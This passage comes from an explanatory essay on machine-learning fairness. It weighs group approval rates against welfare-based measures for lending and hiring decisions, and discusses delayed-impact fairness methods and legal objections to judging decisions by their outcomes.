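Defenders of group rates can reply that a bank knows whom it approved, while nobody directly observes utility. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and it rarely knows what a loan did for the ones it accepted. Baumann et al. and Weerts et al. both acknowledge that utilities are hard to quantify. A lender could also abuse its discretion in setting them. In the example with policy A, it could change the worst-off group from group 1 to group 4 by revising the value of a default from −0.5 to −0.7, and an outside auditor would struggle to prove either figure wrong. The approval rates would stay at 0.30 and 0.70 whatever value the lender claimed.

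A rate can also be a good proxy for welfare under conditions stated in advance. In Weerts and colleagues' hiring example, every candidate is qualified enough to benefit from an interview. If biased reviews have lowered the scores of everyone in one group by roughly the same amount, lowering that group's cut-off by that amount corrects the error. A rate is a much weaker proxy in lending and medicine, where a wrong approval can do serious harm.

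Some of that harm can be measured afterward. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a classification algorithm that lets the user cap the probability of returning a model with unfair long-term effects. According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), such methods estimate delayed impact from outcomes that people later experienced. They work only if someone collects those outcomes, and they still need a definition of a good outcome. Liu and colleagues suggest using such knowledge to choose the lending rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score within a limit on the bank's lost profit.

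Recent work has widened the argument from individual metrics to the purpose of machine learning. Rosenfeld and Xu, for example, argued in 2026 that welfare should be its guiding principle. Baumann's dissertation provides some support for this view, with cases where fairness constraints made some subgroups significantly worse off. But Baumann derives separate criteria for fields such as insurance pricing rather than a single welfare objective, arguing that the right metric depends on the setting and on the harms people there may suffer. Baumann also notes that most commercial systems pursue goals other than social benefit, so a company might agree with the welfare argument and still have little reason to act on it.

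Others object to outcome measures because they see discrimination as a matter of how people are treated. The US Justice Department's objection to liability for unequal outcomes applies to a welfare objective at least as much as to a gap measure, since both judge a decision by its results. Supporters of outcome measures can answer that intent is hard to prove and that an algorithm has none, so unequal results are often the first sign that a system relies on irrelevant characteristics. A lender that already maximises welfare therefore has a reason to keep reporting each group's rate, because an anonymous welfare score, which ignores who receives each outcome, would not change if all the refusals fell on one group.
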